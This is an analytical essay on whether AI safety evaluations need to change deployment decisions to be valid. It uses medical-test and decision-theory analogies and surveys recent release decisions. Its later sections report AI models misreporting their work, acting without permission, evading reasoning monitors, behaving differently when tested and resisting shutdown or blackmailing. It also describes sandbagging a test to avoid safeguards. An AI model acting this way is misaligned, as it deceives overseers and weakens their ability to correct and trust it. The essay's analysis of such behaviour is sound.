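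Early treatment also made women feel worse sooner. *Management of relapsed ovarian cancer*, another review, reports that women in the early group had 7.2 months of good overall health, compared with 9.2 months in the delayed group. In EORTC's *Delaying chemotherapy can benefit women with relapsed ovarian cancer* (2010), Rustin said women were at no disadvantage if their doctors didn't measure CA-125 routinely.

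Both groups had the same blood test, and it was just as accurate for the women whose results stayed hidden. The groups differed in whether doctors acted on the results. The limitation was the chemotherapy, which didn't clearly extend life when doctors started it earlier. If a new drug worked much better on small tumours, the same test might become useful.

The biology test could fail in the same way. The developer might respond to a score of 74 by adding filters three months earlier than planned. If determined novices can easily get around the filters, the test will have changed the decision without making anyone safer, and legitimate biologists will have had their requests refused for three extra months.

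### Two fewer days of antibiotics

Procalcitonin, another substance in the blood, tends to rise during bacterial infections. Doctors in intensive care can measure it repeatedly and stop antibiotics once it has fallen far enough. *From Biomarker Measurement to Clinical Utility* (Faviou, Economidou and colleagues, 2026) describes several reviews that pooled randomised trials of this approach. The most recent found that using procalcitonin shortened antibiotic treatment by an average of 2.0 days (95% range 1.4 to 2.6). Patients' risk of dying was 0.95 times the risk under usual care (range 0.83 to 1.07). The test clearly changed treatment, but its effect on survival was unclear. An earlier review of 26 trials, with 9,048 critically ill patients, found signs of lower mortality but also more frequent recurrent infections.

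Whether shorter antibiotic treatment counts as a better outcome depends on what doctors are trying to achieve. It can spare patients side effects and slow the spread of resistant bacteria, so a hospital could reasonably call the procalcitonin test a success if it adopted the test to use fewer antibiotics, but not if it did so to save lives. With CA-125, doctors gave chemotherapy earlier and patients lost months of good health as a result, whereas using procalcitonin to shorten treatment seems worthwhile even if it saves nobody's life.

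The benefit also depends on the rule doctors follow. Faviou and colleagues report that when doctors used procalcitonin to decide whether to intensify treatment, instead of when to stop it, patients didn't get the same benefit and could end up with more treatment. They therefore recommend evaluating the measurement, its interpretation and the decision rule as one strategy. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to study the biology test along with the threshold of 70 and the safeguards that follow.

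A test that changes decisions in one place may not change them in another. Measuring C-reactive protein, a general sign of inflammation, can help family doctors decide whether a patient with a cough needs antibiotics. Across 12 trials, giving doctors a rapid version of this test reduced prescriptions from an estimated 516 to 397 per 1,000 patients. But in a French trial of 404 patients, 43.0% of those who had the test received antibiotics, compared with 47.7% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Faviou and colleagues suggest that results vary with doctors' habits, how closely they follow the rule for acting on the result, and which patients they see. AI developers differ in similar ways, so proof that a biology evaluation changed decisions at one company would be weak evidence that it would do so at another.

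Better measurement can also fail to improve outcomes. In one trial, hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Among 10,360 patients with heart damage, the new test identified 1,771 whom the old one had missed. Before hospitals put the new test into use, 15% of such patients had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year. Afterwards, 12% did, but there was no clear improvement after adjustment for other differences. Only about a third of the newly identified patients had the kind of heart attack that doctors usually order the test to detect.

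Doctors can also make an old test more useful by interpreting it better. D-dimer is a substance whose level rises when the body breaks down a blood clot, but it also rises with age, so a fixed cut-off leads to unnecessary scans for many older people. Researchers kept the laboratory measurement the same but raised the cut-off with age. The share of patients aged 75 or over in whom doctors could use D-dimer to rule out a clot in the lung rose from 6.4% to 29.7%, and the new cut-off missed no additional clots. Most of the benefit came from avoiding scans, so a test can be useful without detecting a problem.

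### Consequences as a condition for AI testing

The nearest equivalent in AI safety is a recommendation from Google DeepMind. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that evaluation "must have real consequences" to have any impact. They want developers to run tests early enough to influence decisions and to share the results with decision-makers. They also ask for well-staffed evaluation teams that are separate from the people building the model and have incentives to be accurate.

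Faviou and colleagues describe a trial of a faster procedure for ruling out heart attacks. The procedure was safe but didn't clearly get more patients home within four hours, and the investigators attributed much of this to slow results from central laboratories. Similarly, even a perfectly accurate biology score can't inform the decision to release an AI model if it arrives the day after release.

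Weidinger and colleagues treat consequences as a condition for impact and discuss validity separately. They say a test lacks validity if it captures only part of what it is supposed to measure or if its results don't hold in new situations. One of their examples is a test for harmful stereotypes that counted associations between pairs of words, including innocuous pairs such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". Giving that test real consequences would have led developers to act on a flawed score.

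Weidinger and colleagues also warn that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, which can happen when developers run the same test repeatedly to track their progress. The problem is worse when the score has consequences. If a score of 70 triggers expensive safeguards, the developer has a reason to get the score down to 69 by whatever means is easiest, such as training the model to answer these particular questions badly. A test that influences decisions therefore needs more protection than one that nobody uses. They recommend keeping the tests that provide public assurance separate from the ones that developers use to improve their models, and keeping the contents of the public assurance tests secret from developers.

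Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Position*, a paper on whether benchmarks can show that medical AI is ready for use. They argue that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but never to justify deploying them. Some models with the best scores have failed at related tasks in real clinics, they write, while others with modest scores have brought real benefits. They want prospective studies, which follow a system as people use it, and policies that reward this kind of evidence. Another version of the abstract makes the milder claim that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness". That wording leaves room for an unusually informative benchmark, whereas the stricter claim would apply even to an excellent one, because the benefit of a medical system also depends on the clinic that uses it.

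Both versions can accept that benchmarks measure something real. If high scores had no connection with real ability, they would be useless for finding promising models. In *Position*, a paper on construct validity in medical benchmarks, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) ask for benchmarks that better represent the real tasks, which is compatible with also requiring evidence of improved outcomes. A hospital could use a more realistic benchmark to choose three systems to try, then run a prospective study to find out whether any of them helped patients. Raman and colleagues likewise regard benchmarks as necessary but insufficient.

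*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes the missing evidence in more detail. It recommends comparing people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI, so that nobody credits the AI with gains that people would have made without it. It applies this reasoning to the Epic Sepsis Model, software that alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Recalculating how accurately the software predicts sepsis wouldn't show whether it helped. Researchers would also need to know whether the alerts added anything to what staff already did. They could find out how often staff ignored alerts by checking when alerts were sent, what staff did and which alerts they overrode. An AI developer could keep similar records of when each safety result arrived, who read it and what they did next.

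### Tests without a law behind them

Some people who want governments to ban superintelligent AI argue that finding a dangerous ability protects nobody unless a law then stops the company from building or releasing the model. They also think testing may do harm by drawing money and talented people away from campaigning for such a law.

They also object that testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. If leading experts warn that a technology could kill everyone, they say, companies should have to prove that their work is safe before continuing, but evaluations let them continue until somebody else proves that a particular model is dangerous. Finally, they question whether outside testers are independent. Companies decide which testers get access, when, and under what confidentiality terms, and many testers used to work at the companies or may want to in future.

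These critics would see little value even in a test that perfectly identified dangerous models if companies were free to ignore it. Their argument is about whether the tests are worth the money and effort, not whether they measure well. The answer depends on what else that money and effort would achieve.

Defenders of testing reply that lawmakers find it hard to restrict dangerous abilities before anyone knows how to detect them. Once there are working tests and experienced testers, a legislature can require their use instead of creating a new system. Some requirements already exist, including California's rule on publishing thresholds. Critics can answer that voluntary testing may also reassure lawmakers and delay stronger rules. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether testers say publicly what their results imply.

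This reply works better for some laws than for others. A law against releasing models that can help novices make pathogens would need something like the biology test to identify those models. A ban on training any model above a certain size would mostly need a way to measure size. So someone who thinks only a size-based ban would be safe has less reason to value the tests.

### When testing makes a release look safe

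The best argument for requiring evidence of impact is that testing can make a release look responsible when the developer had already decided on it. Suppose again that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that the biology test flags nine of them along with nine harmless ones. If developers hold back every flagged model, they release 82 models, one of which (1.2%) is dangerous. If they release all 100 regardless of the scores, 10% are dangerous. Either way, they can truthfully say they tested every model before release. If they ignored the results, a customer who assumes they acted on them will underestimate the danger by a factor of about eight.

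A more accurate test makes this problem worse. If the test were perfect and everybody knew it, customers who trusted developers to act on it would think the released models carried no risk, while the true risk from developers who ignored it would still be 10%. Better questions, more runs and a larger trial with novices would strengthen public confidence without making the releases safer. People who insist on demonstrated impact are right that good measurement can't solve the problem. They can add that the developer benefits from the false impression and so has little reason to correct it.

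The customer in this example has been misled about the developer, though, not about what the test measures. Publishing the scores would correct much of the false impression. Half of the flagged models are dangerous, so a customer who learns that a model scored 74 should put its chance of being dangerous at about 1 in 2, whatever the developer decided. For a model that scored 58, the chance is about 1 in 82. An evaluation that the developer ignored can therefore still help customers, journalists and regulators if they can see the score and have reason to trust it.

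Publishing evaluation results doesn't help people who can't act on them, such as someone who might catch a pathogen that a stranger made with a model's help. For their sake, if a company says its testing keeps the public safe, it is reasonable to expect evidence that the company changes its decisions when results are bad and that its safeguards work, because that is a claim about outcomes. If the company says only that its model scored 74, it needs evidence only for the score.

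### Tests for research, law and the public

Many evaluations are not tied to a release decision. CA-125 is again a useful comparison, because it has a use besides monitoring women in remission. A fall in CA-125 during treatment suggests that a drug is shrinking the tumour. Meyer and Rustin cite an analysis of 1,396 patients in early trials of 14 drugs, in which response rates based on CA-125 agreed with those from standard methods. Researchers could therefore use a cheap blood test to decide which drugs deserved further study. The disappointing result of the monitoring trial didn't make the marker less useful for this purpose.

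AI researchers also use tests to choose between methods. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) examined whether such tests need to resemble real medical decisions. It compared algorithms on randomly generated prediction tasks and on clinically meaningful ones. The algorithms that did best on one kind of task generally did best on the other, and the rankings mostly held across two datasets. Randomly generated tasks may therefore be enough for a researcher who wants to know which of two algorithms is better. The evidence that rankings carry over between datasets is preliminary because only two were tested. The paper still recommends clinically meaningful tasks for deciding whether to deploy a system.

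A safety researcher could likewise use the biology test to compare two ways of removing dangerous knowledge from a model. If one method lowers the score from 74 to 40 and the other only to 68, the researcher has learned something useful, even if no company releases either version. The result might affect a release several years later, after other researchers have improved the method, but nobody could have identified that release at the time of the test.

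Lawmakers and the public may also need results that don't bear on any particular release. If scores on the biology test rise from 30 to 74 over three generations of models, a legislature has a reason to prepare rules before the fourth generation, even if every developer was right to release the first three. Campaigners for a ban similarly cite experiments in which models resisted being shut down or tried blackmail.

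Someone who holds the demanding view could accept all these uses by requiring only that a test change somebody's decision at some time. But then a researcher's choice of method and a voter's change of mind would both count, and almost any test whose results people read could pass. To exclude a test that only makes a company look careful, they would have to specify a decision and an outcome. In the CA-125 trial, the decision was whether to start chemotherapy earlier, and the outcome was how long the women lived.

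## Can an evaluation be valid if no decision depends on it?

Whether a test is relevant to a decision depends on how often it is wrong, how likely the model is to be dangerous, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A test can therefore measure well even if no result should change anyone's decision.

### What a test is worth

Psychologists who helped employers choose staff had worked out much of this by the 1950s. Roach (1984) traces the history in *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, a review for the US Air Force. In 1939, Taylor and Russell showed that even a slightly valid test raises the share of new employees who succeed, compared with hiring at random. Ten years later, Brogden pointed out that the employer's savings also depend on the cost of testing and on how many applicants it must consider for each job. An employer that has to hire nearly everyone who applies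 gains little even from an excellent test.

Lee Cronbach, who had written the 1955 paper on construct validity with Meehl, published a book with Goldine Gleser in 1957. They argued that a test's value depends not just on its accuracy but also on the decision, the rule for using the scores, how good or bad each outcome would be, and what the test costs. They also thought costs were very hard to estimate, and Roach cites a psychologist who saw little sign ten years later that the book had affected how employers chose people.

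Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, generalized the idea in a 1966 paper, which appears in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Engineers already measured the information in a message by how improbable the message was. Howard objected that, by this measure, news of losing all your money on the stock market and news of eating whale steak for supper would contain the same amount of information if the two events were equally improbable. He proposed instead measuring what the news is worth to someone with a choice to make.

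The expected value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by choosing after learning something rather than before. For someone who cares only about average gains and losses, it is also the most they should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that for risk-averse people, researchers measure it either as an increase in expected utility or as a maximum price.

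In Howard's main example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its competitors' lowest bid. Learning the lowest bid would double its expected profit, while learning its own costs would add less than 4%, even though the range of possible bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. The company could decide whether to win the contract if it knew the lowest bid, but knowing its costs would only help it avoid contracts that would lose money.

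Howard also calculated what a clairvoyant's perfect answer would be worth, because no real study of the same question can be worth more.

### The probability at which safeguards pay

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes 100 units of harm. Safeguards prevent all of that harm, but they have downsides equivalent to 5 units whether or not the model is dangerous. If the probability that the model is dangerous is *p*, releasing it without safeguards causes 100*p* units of harm on average, so the safeguards are worth adding when *p* is above 5%.

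Doctors call this probability a treatment threshold. It is separate from the biology test's threshold of 70, which is a score. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the general formula:

threshold = *L*/(*L* + *P*)

*L* is the loss from treating someone who is healthy, and *P* is the gain from treating someone who is ill. Here *L* is 5 and *P* is 95, because the safeguards cause a loss of 5 but prevent a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. A threshold of 5% therefore reflects a value judgement that missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as applying safeguards to a harmless one.

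The threshold also depends on how well the safeguards work. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of patients. Only people whose risk is above 10% should take it. Likewise, if the developer's safeguards prevented only half the harm, its threshold would rise to 10%. If they prevented less than a twentieth, they would never be worth adding, so no biology score could change the decision.

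Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out when a doctor should order a test. The doctor should neither test nor treat if disease is very unlikely, and should treat without testing if it is very likely. A test is worth doing only between these extremes, where its result could move the probability of disease across the threshold for treatment.

Suppose the biology test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A high score then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 80/10, or eight, and a low score multiplies them by 20/90, or about 0.22. The developer's threshold of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. A high score can therefore move the developer's estimate above the threshold only if it started above about 0.65%, and a low score can move it below the threshold only if it started below about 19%. If running the test costs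 1, it is worth running only if the estimate started between about 2% and 15%.

### One test and four developers

Four developers face the same possible losses but disagree, before they see a score, about how likely their models are to be dangerous. The table gives each developer's estimate of this probability before and after the test, and the expected loss if the developer makes the best available choice.

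| Probability before the test | Best choice without the test | After a low score | After a high score | Loss without the test | Loss with the test | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | No safeguards | 0.04% | 1.6% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4% | No safeguards | 0.9% | 25% | 4.00 | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| 10% | Safeguards | 2.4% | 47% | 5.00 | 2.85 | 2.15 |
| 40% | Safeguards | 13% | 84% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

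To derive the third row, suppose there are 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. The test flags eight of the dangerous models and nine of the harmless ones. The developer adds safeguards to these 17, which costs 85, and releases the other 83 without safeguards. Two of those 83 are dangerous, and together they cost 200. The total is 285, or 2.85 per model, compared with 5 per model if the developer had added safeguards to all 100.

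The developer that starts at 40% should keep the safeguards even after a low score, because 13% is still well above 5%. If it dropped them anyway, its expected loss would rise from 5 to 9.9. The developer that starts at 0.2% should still release without safeguards after a high score, because the score would probably be a false alarm.

The test has the same 100 questions and error rates for all four developers. If a test had to change decisions to be valid, this one would be valid only for the two developers whose decisions it changed.

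Kane's approach ties validity to a stated use, so the developer's prior probability is part of what has to be defended. The inference from "this model scored below 70" to "release it without safeguards" is justified if that prior is 10% and unjustified if it is 40%. But the inference fails at 40% because releasing the model without safeguards would be a bad decision, whether or not the managers did it.

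A test's accuracy can still affect whether a decision depends on it, because a more accurate test can be useful to someone who had no reason to consult it before. A perfect test would save the fourth developer 3 per model. An imperfect test could also be useful, since with the same specificity and a sensitivity above about 93%, a low score would bring that developer below 5%.

The right cut-off score also depends on how likely the problem seemed before the test. Faviou and colleagues describe a study in which doctors used two D-dimer cut-offs to rule out a blood clot in the lung, 1,000 ng/mL for patients who seemed unlikely to have one and 500 ng/mL for those at moderate risk. They scanned 34.3% of patients, compared with an estimated 51.9% under the usual single cut-off. A developer that is already fairly worried about its model should require a lower biology score before it feels reassured.

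### Net benefit

Accuracy figures on their own don't reveal any of this. *Decision analysis for the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (2008) points out that it is unclear how accurate a test has to be before doctors should use it. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that takes the consequences of errors into account. They reasoned that the probability at which a patient would choose treatment reveals how that patient weighs a missed disease against an unnecessary treatment. Their measure, net benefit, uses this weight:

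net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Prevalence is the share of cases that really are dangerous, and *w* is the odds at the threshold, here 1/19. For the developer with 10% prevalence, the test has a net benefit of 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9/19 = 0.075, equivalent to catching 7.5 dangerous models in every 100 with no false alarms. The net benefit is 0.053 if every model gets safeguards and 0 if none do. The test's net benefit is 0.0226 higher than the better of these alternatives, and since each catch is worth 95, the saving is 2.15, as in the table. At 40% prevalence, adding safeguards to every model has a higher net benefit (0.368) than using the test (0.317).

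The best strategy can also differ between people who face the same risk. In an invented study by Vickers and colleagues of men who might have aggressive prostate cancer, a statistical model of each man's risk is the best guide to who should have a biopsy, except for men who would want one even at a risk below 2 or 3%. These men should have one without consulting the model. In the biology case, a developer whose safeguards cost 20 instead of 5 would have a threshold of 20%. Starting at 40%, it would save 4.4 per model by using the test that was worth nothing to its more cautious competitor.

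Net benefit measured in one setting may not hold in another. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* recommends adjusting it when the average risk in the study differs from the average risk where people will use the predictions.

Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if its advantage isn't statistically significant. For example, someone hurrying home should take a bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35, without waiting for proof that it is faster. By this reasoning, a developer could start using the biology test before anyone had shown that it changes decisions.

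But the calculation can't replace evidence about measurement, because it requires good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and nobody has those for real biology tests. If the true sensitivity were 40%, the developer who started at 10% would still have a probability of about 7% after a low score, so it should keep the safeguards whatever the score.

### Why counting changed decisions misleads

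An outsider who can't see these probabilities might judge a test by how often a developer changes its plans afterward, but that count can be a badly misleading measure of the test's value. For the developer at 4%, the test saves 2.56 per model, but only 12.8% of models score 70 or more, so the developer keeps its plan to release without safeguards the other 87.2% of the time. The chance that the test changes nothing in five releases is 0.872⁵, or about 50%. After 20 releases, there is still a 6% chance that it has never changed anything. A regulator that withdrew support from tests with no effect in their first five releases would abandon this one about half the time.

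The developer at 10% plans to add safeguards, so a score of 74 only confirms its plan. The test changes the decision when the score is low and the developer drops safeguards it would otherwise have used. To outsiders, dropping them could look as if the company tested its model and did nothing.

Changing more decisions also doesn't necessarily bring a larger benefit. The developer at 10% changes its plan for 83% of its models and saves 2.15 on each model it tests, less than the developer at 4%, who changes its plan for only 12.8%. The savings at 4% come from safer releases, while those at 10% come from releases that are cheaper but slightly more dangerous, since two models in 100 are now dangerous and unguarded, where there would have been none without the test. Someone who wanted evaluations to change decisions only to increase safety would call the test a success at 4% and a failure at 10%.

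### Bad tests that people obey

A worthless test can change many decisions if managers trust it. Suppose the developer at 4% replaces the biology test with a coin toss, or with a program that flags every model, just as another program labelled every R-Judge record unsafe.

| Test that the developer obeys | Decisions changed | Expected loss | Compared with no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology test | 12.8% | 1.44 | 2.56 better |
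| Coin toss | 50% | 4.50 | 0.50 worse |
| Flags every model | 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 worse |

In this example, the tests that change more decisions are worse tests. If a company reported only how often its evaluations had changed a release, the coin could look about four times as influential as the biology test.

People can also do harm by misreporting the results of a good test. Vickers and colleagues imagine someone dividing every predicted cancer risk by ten. The predictions would still rank patients correctly, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and decline a biopsy. If someone at the third developer made the same mistake after a high score, the 47% probability would become 4.7%, just under the threshold, and the developer would release the model without safeguards.

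Changing decisions is neither necessary nor sufficient for an evaluation to measure well. An auditor judging whether a test should have influenced decisions needs to see its error rates as well as the list of decisions it affected.

### A threshold that moves after the score

So far, the developers have all used the same 5% threshold. Suppose the developer that starts with a 10% probability of danger runs the test and gets a 74, which raises the probability to 47%. Its managers then announce that they will accept any probability below 50%, so they release the model without safeguards. They would have done the same after a low score. This developer therefore releases every model without safeguards, with an expected loss of 10. Without a test, it would have added safeguards and lost 5.

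An accurate test has therefore doubled the expected loss, because the managers use it only as permission. It has also changed every decision they make, so a record of their plans before and after testing would be excellent evidence that the test had an impact.

Companies do revise their thresholds, and can have good reasons to. The developer might discover that its filters block far more legitimate biologists than it thought, and this added burden would justify a higher threshold. But a biology score gives no evidence about how many legitimate biologists the filters block. If managers cite new evidence about the filters, an outsider can ask when they learned it and whether they would have made the same revision after a score of 58.

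After a surprising score, managers might instead conclude that the test is less accurate than they believed, perhaps because several models they know to be harmless also scored above 70. That conclusion changes the probability but not the threshold. It is a claim about measurement that outside testers can check.

### A test that works before anyone runs it

The usual calculation treats the probability of danger as fixed, but a developer that expects a test may build a different model. Suppose a law requires outside testers to run the biology test and requires safeguards for any model that scores 70 or more. To avoid the safeguards, the developer removes pathogen research from its training data, which lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 0.5%. The model scores 30, and the developer releases it as planned.

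No release decision has changed, and none should have depended on the score, because even a high score would have raised the probability to only 3.9%. The value of the information is therefore zero, but the requirement to test has removed 95% of the danger. If legislators repealed the law because years of testing had changed no release decisions, developers might stop filtering their data.

This is the best case for a test that seems to do nothing, but it still involves decisions. The developer changed how it trained the model because it expected a bad score to have consequences. The law has to require safeguards at 70 even though a high score for a filtered model would usually be a false alarm. If developers learned that officials waived the rule in such cases, they would have less reason to filter.

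Deterrence isn't evidence of good measurement either. Drivers slow down for a speed camera with no film in it. The biology test could deter developers from training on pathogen research even if its scores were close to random, as long as developers believed such training would raise the scores.

### Evidence that builds up over years

A result that wouldn't change a decision by itself can still change it when combined with other results. For the developer who started at 0.2%, one high score raises the probability to 1.6%, which isn't enough to justify safeguards. If a second test with the same error rates also gives a high score, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the probability rises to 11%, and the developer should add safeguards. Neither test alone reduces this developer's expected loss, but using both reduces it by about 0.07 per model, or roughly a third. For the developer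 who started at 40%, two low scores would lower the probability to about 3% and justify dropping the safeguards.

Howard found the same pattern in his bidding problem. If the company's expected profit starts at 27 units, learning the lowest competing bid adds 27 and learning the company's own costs adds 1. Learning both adds 29, because the company can then avoid every contract that would lose money.

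Crediting only the result that came just before a change of plan therefore gives all the credit to the second biology test and none to the first. This matters for research that informs laws, where the decision may come ten years after the first result and rest on dozens of others. But it doesn't justify funding every test. Running the same 100 questions twice gives much less evidence than running two different tests, since a flaw in the questions would affect both scores.

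### The dispute over Cybench and RE-Bench

In an online exchange about a programme to fund AI evaluations, a critic claimed that nobody can use tests like Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering tasks) to inform decisions. The critic also thought that people already know enough about what current models can do to respond appropriately, and that safety policies mainly serve to make companies look responsible.

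One of the people behind the programme replied that companies weren't its main audience and that many people who doubt the risk of an AI catastrophe do so sincerely. The same person called the two benchmarks useful but imperfect proxies for abilities relevant to cyberattacks and to automating AI research, and added that company policies and regulatory proposals already draw on such tests, though the tests would need to be harder and more robust to be dependable.

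Like the developer at 40%, the critic could not be reassured by any low score, and is right to disregard the benchmarks when making their own choices. But the claim that the benchmarks support no decision at all would have to hold for people with other starting points too. An official who puts the danger at 4% and would act at 5% could have good reason to act on a high score.

The reply doesn't show that any such official exists. People may consult a benchmark when they write policies even if its scores give them no good reason to change a decision. A defender of Cybench would need to name someone with a choice to make and a possible score that should change it. That score would also have to be considerably more likely from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. If nearly every new model solves nearly every task, a high score should barely change anyone's estimate of whether a model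 is dangerous, and the critic's conclusion would be right for a reason the critic didn't give. Harder tasks could fix that problem, but they wouldn't make the score relevant to an official who has already decided.

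## Have evaluations changed deployment decisions?

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a release and gave poor results on its own tests as the reason. Sceptics of safety testing sometimes claim that no company has ever blocked, delayed or constrained a model because of an evaluation, but that is no longer tenable. Leicht made a milder complaint around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, writing that worrying results increasingly accompanied new releases and had no tangible effect on them. The other cases in which an evaluation may have changed a decision are weaker evidence, mostly because outsiders can't tell what the company would have done if the tests had gone differently.

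### Safeguards after an inconclusive test

On three occasions between May 2025 and February 2026, according to their own announcements, developers released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models were dangerous.

| Model | What the developer tested | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Help with biological and chemical weapons | It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold | Added filters for weapons-related requests and tighter security against theft |
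| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Help with biological and chemical weapons | It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm | Treated the model as High anyway and added the matching safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Skill at hacking | It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but couldn't rule it out | Treated the model as High, a first for OpenAI in cybersecurity |

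The developers released all three models without delay but restricted what people could do with them. Counting only blocked or delayed releases would therefore miss these cases.

The best evidence that an evaluation changed a deployment decision comes from Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with extra safeguards on the same day it released Claude Sonnet 4 without them. Anthropic's report on the two models describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with Opus 4's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, and people with Sonnet 4's help scored about 1.7 times as high. The company, date and policy were the same for both models, so the different treatment must be due to a difference between the models, and the test results are an obvious candidate. But Opus 4 was also Anthropic's flagship, and the company might have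 added the safeguards whatever the trial found. One critic pointed out that Anthropic kept describing Sonnet 4 as less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous abilities.

Comparing companies suggests that their policies mattered as much as their models' abilities. Another critic judged that OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed Anthropic's threshold, yet had much worse safeguards. If this one person's estimate was right, models of similar ability were released with different safeguards because their developers had promised different things.

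OpenAI would probably have added safeguards to its two models even without the final tests. In June 2025, a month before releasing ChatGPT agent, it announced that it expected its coming models to reach High in biology. In December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Earlier tests had presumably informed those forecasts, so evaluations may still have influenced the safeguards over a longer period, though nobody can trace that influence to one score.

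### Limited access to GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. The company declared that the model had crossed the threshold, rather than saying only that it might have. Two days later, it began giving selected organisations access. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

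OpenAI would probably have limited Astra somehow even after a milder result, because it had already restricted GPT-5.3-Codex on weaker evidence. The Critical rating more likely affected how tight the limits were. Even without a benchmark, OpenAI had good reason to be careful about releasing a model that was better at hacking. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

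### The release that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result changing a release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas of alignment testing, which examines how well a model does what people want. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

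On 28 September OpenAI dropped the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the two problems in an interview. She also said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Zeff's term, "cancellation", proved more accurate because OpenAI later released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

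In this case, unlike the earlier ones, OpenAI had planned to release the model and cancelled after specific bad results. But it also had other reasons to cancel. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, its chief executive Sam Altman was urging the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so OpenAI stood to gain from looking careful. It may also have lost little by cancelling if a better model was nearly ready, since GPT-6.2 came out only seven weeks later.

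But those pressures applied to all of OpenAI's models, and the company didn't withdraw GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is imperfect because withdrawing a product costs more than cancelling one. Still, the poor results best explain why OpenAI held back this model in particular.

OpenAI's safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI therefore held back GPT-6.1, which had got worse, and released GPT-6.2, which had stayed about the same, as one would expect if the tests influenced its decisions. But GPT-6.2 was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which resembles one of GPT-6.1's faults. To judge whether OpenAI applied the same standard both times, an outsider would need to know how large a decline it tolerates.

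The tests may also have become less trustworthy between the two decisions. GPT-6.2 showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested could meet the standard GPT-6.1 missed without being any safer. If GPT-6.2 did this, its results were not a good reason to release it, even though the tests were right to stop GPT-6.1. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, and concludes that a similar score means OpenAI is losing ground.

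### Smaller changes and longer holds

OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 also describes a smaller decision that is easier to trace. The company found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. thezvi thinks this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI had little reason to invent this account, since it makes the models look worse. Without the test, the company would presumably have released them with their original settings. Patricia Paskov, who works on standards for evaluators, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides on a release. Counting only cancelled launches leaves out the changes made in that cycle.

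Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a launch. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The company released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. OpenAI's policy allows this, but the ratings constrained the model only if those safeguards work.

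Anthropic announced two separate decisions on 30 November 2026, neither based on a published test result. One was to delay the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He said Anthropic might extend it if its safety and security work was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A delay to training isn't a deployment decision, though it will probably postpone one.

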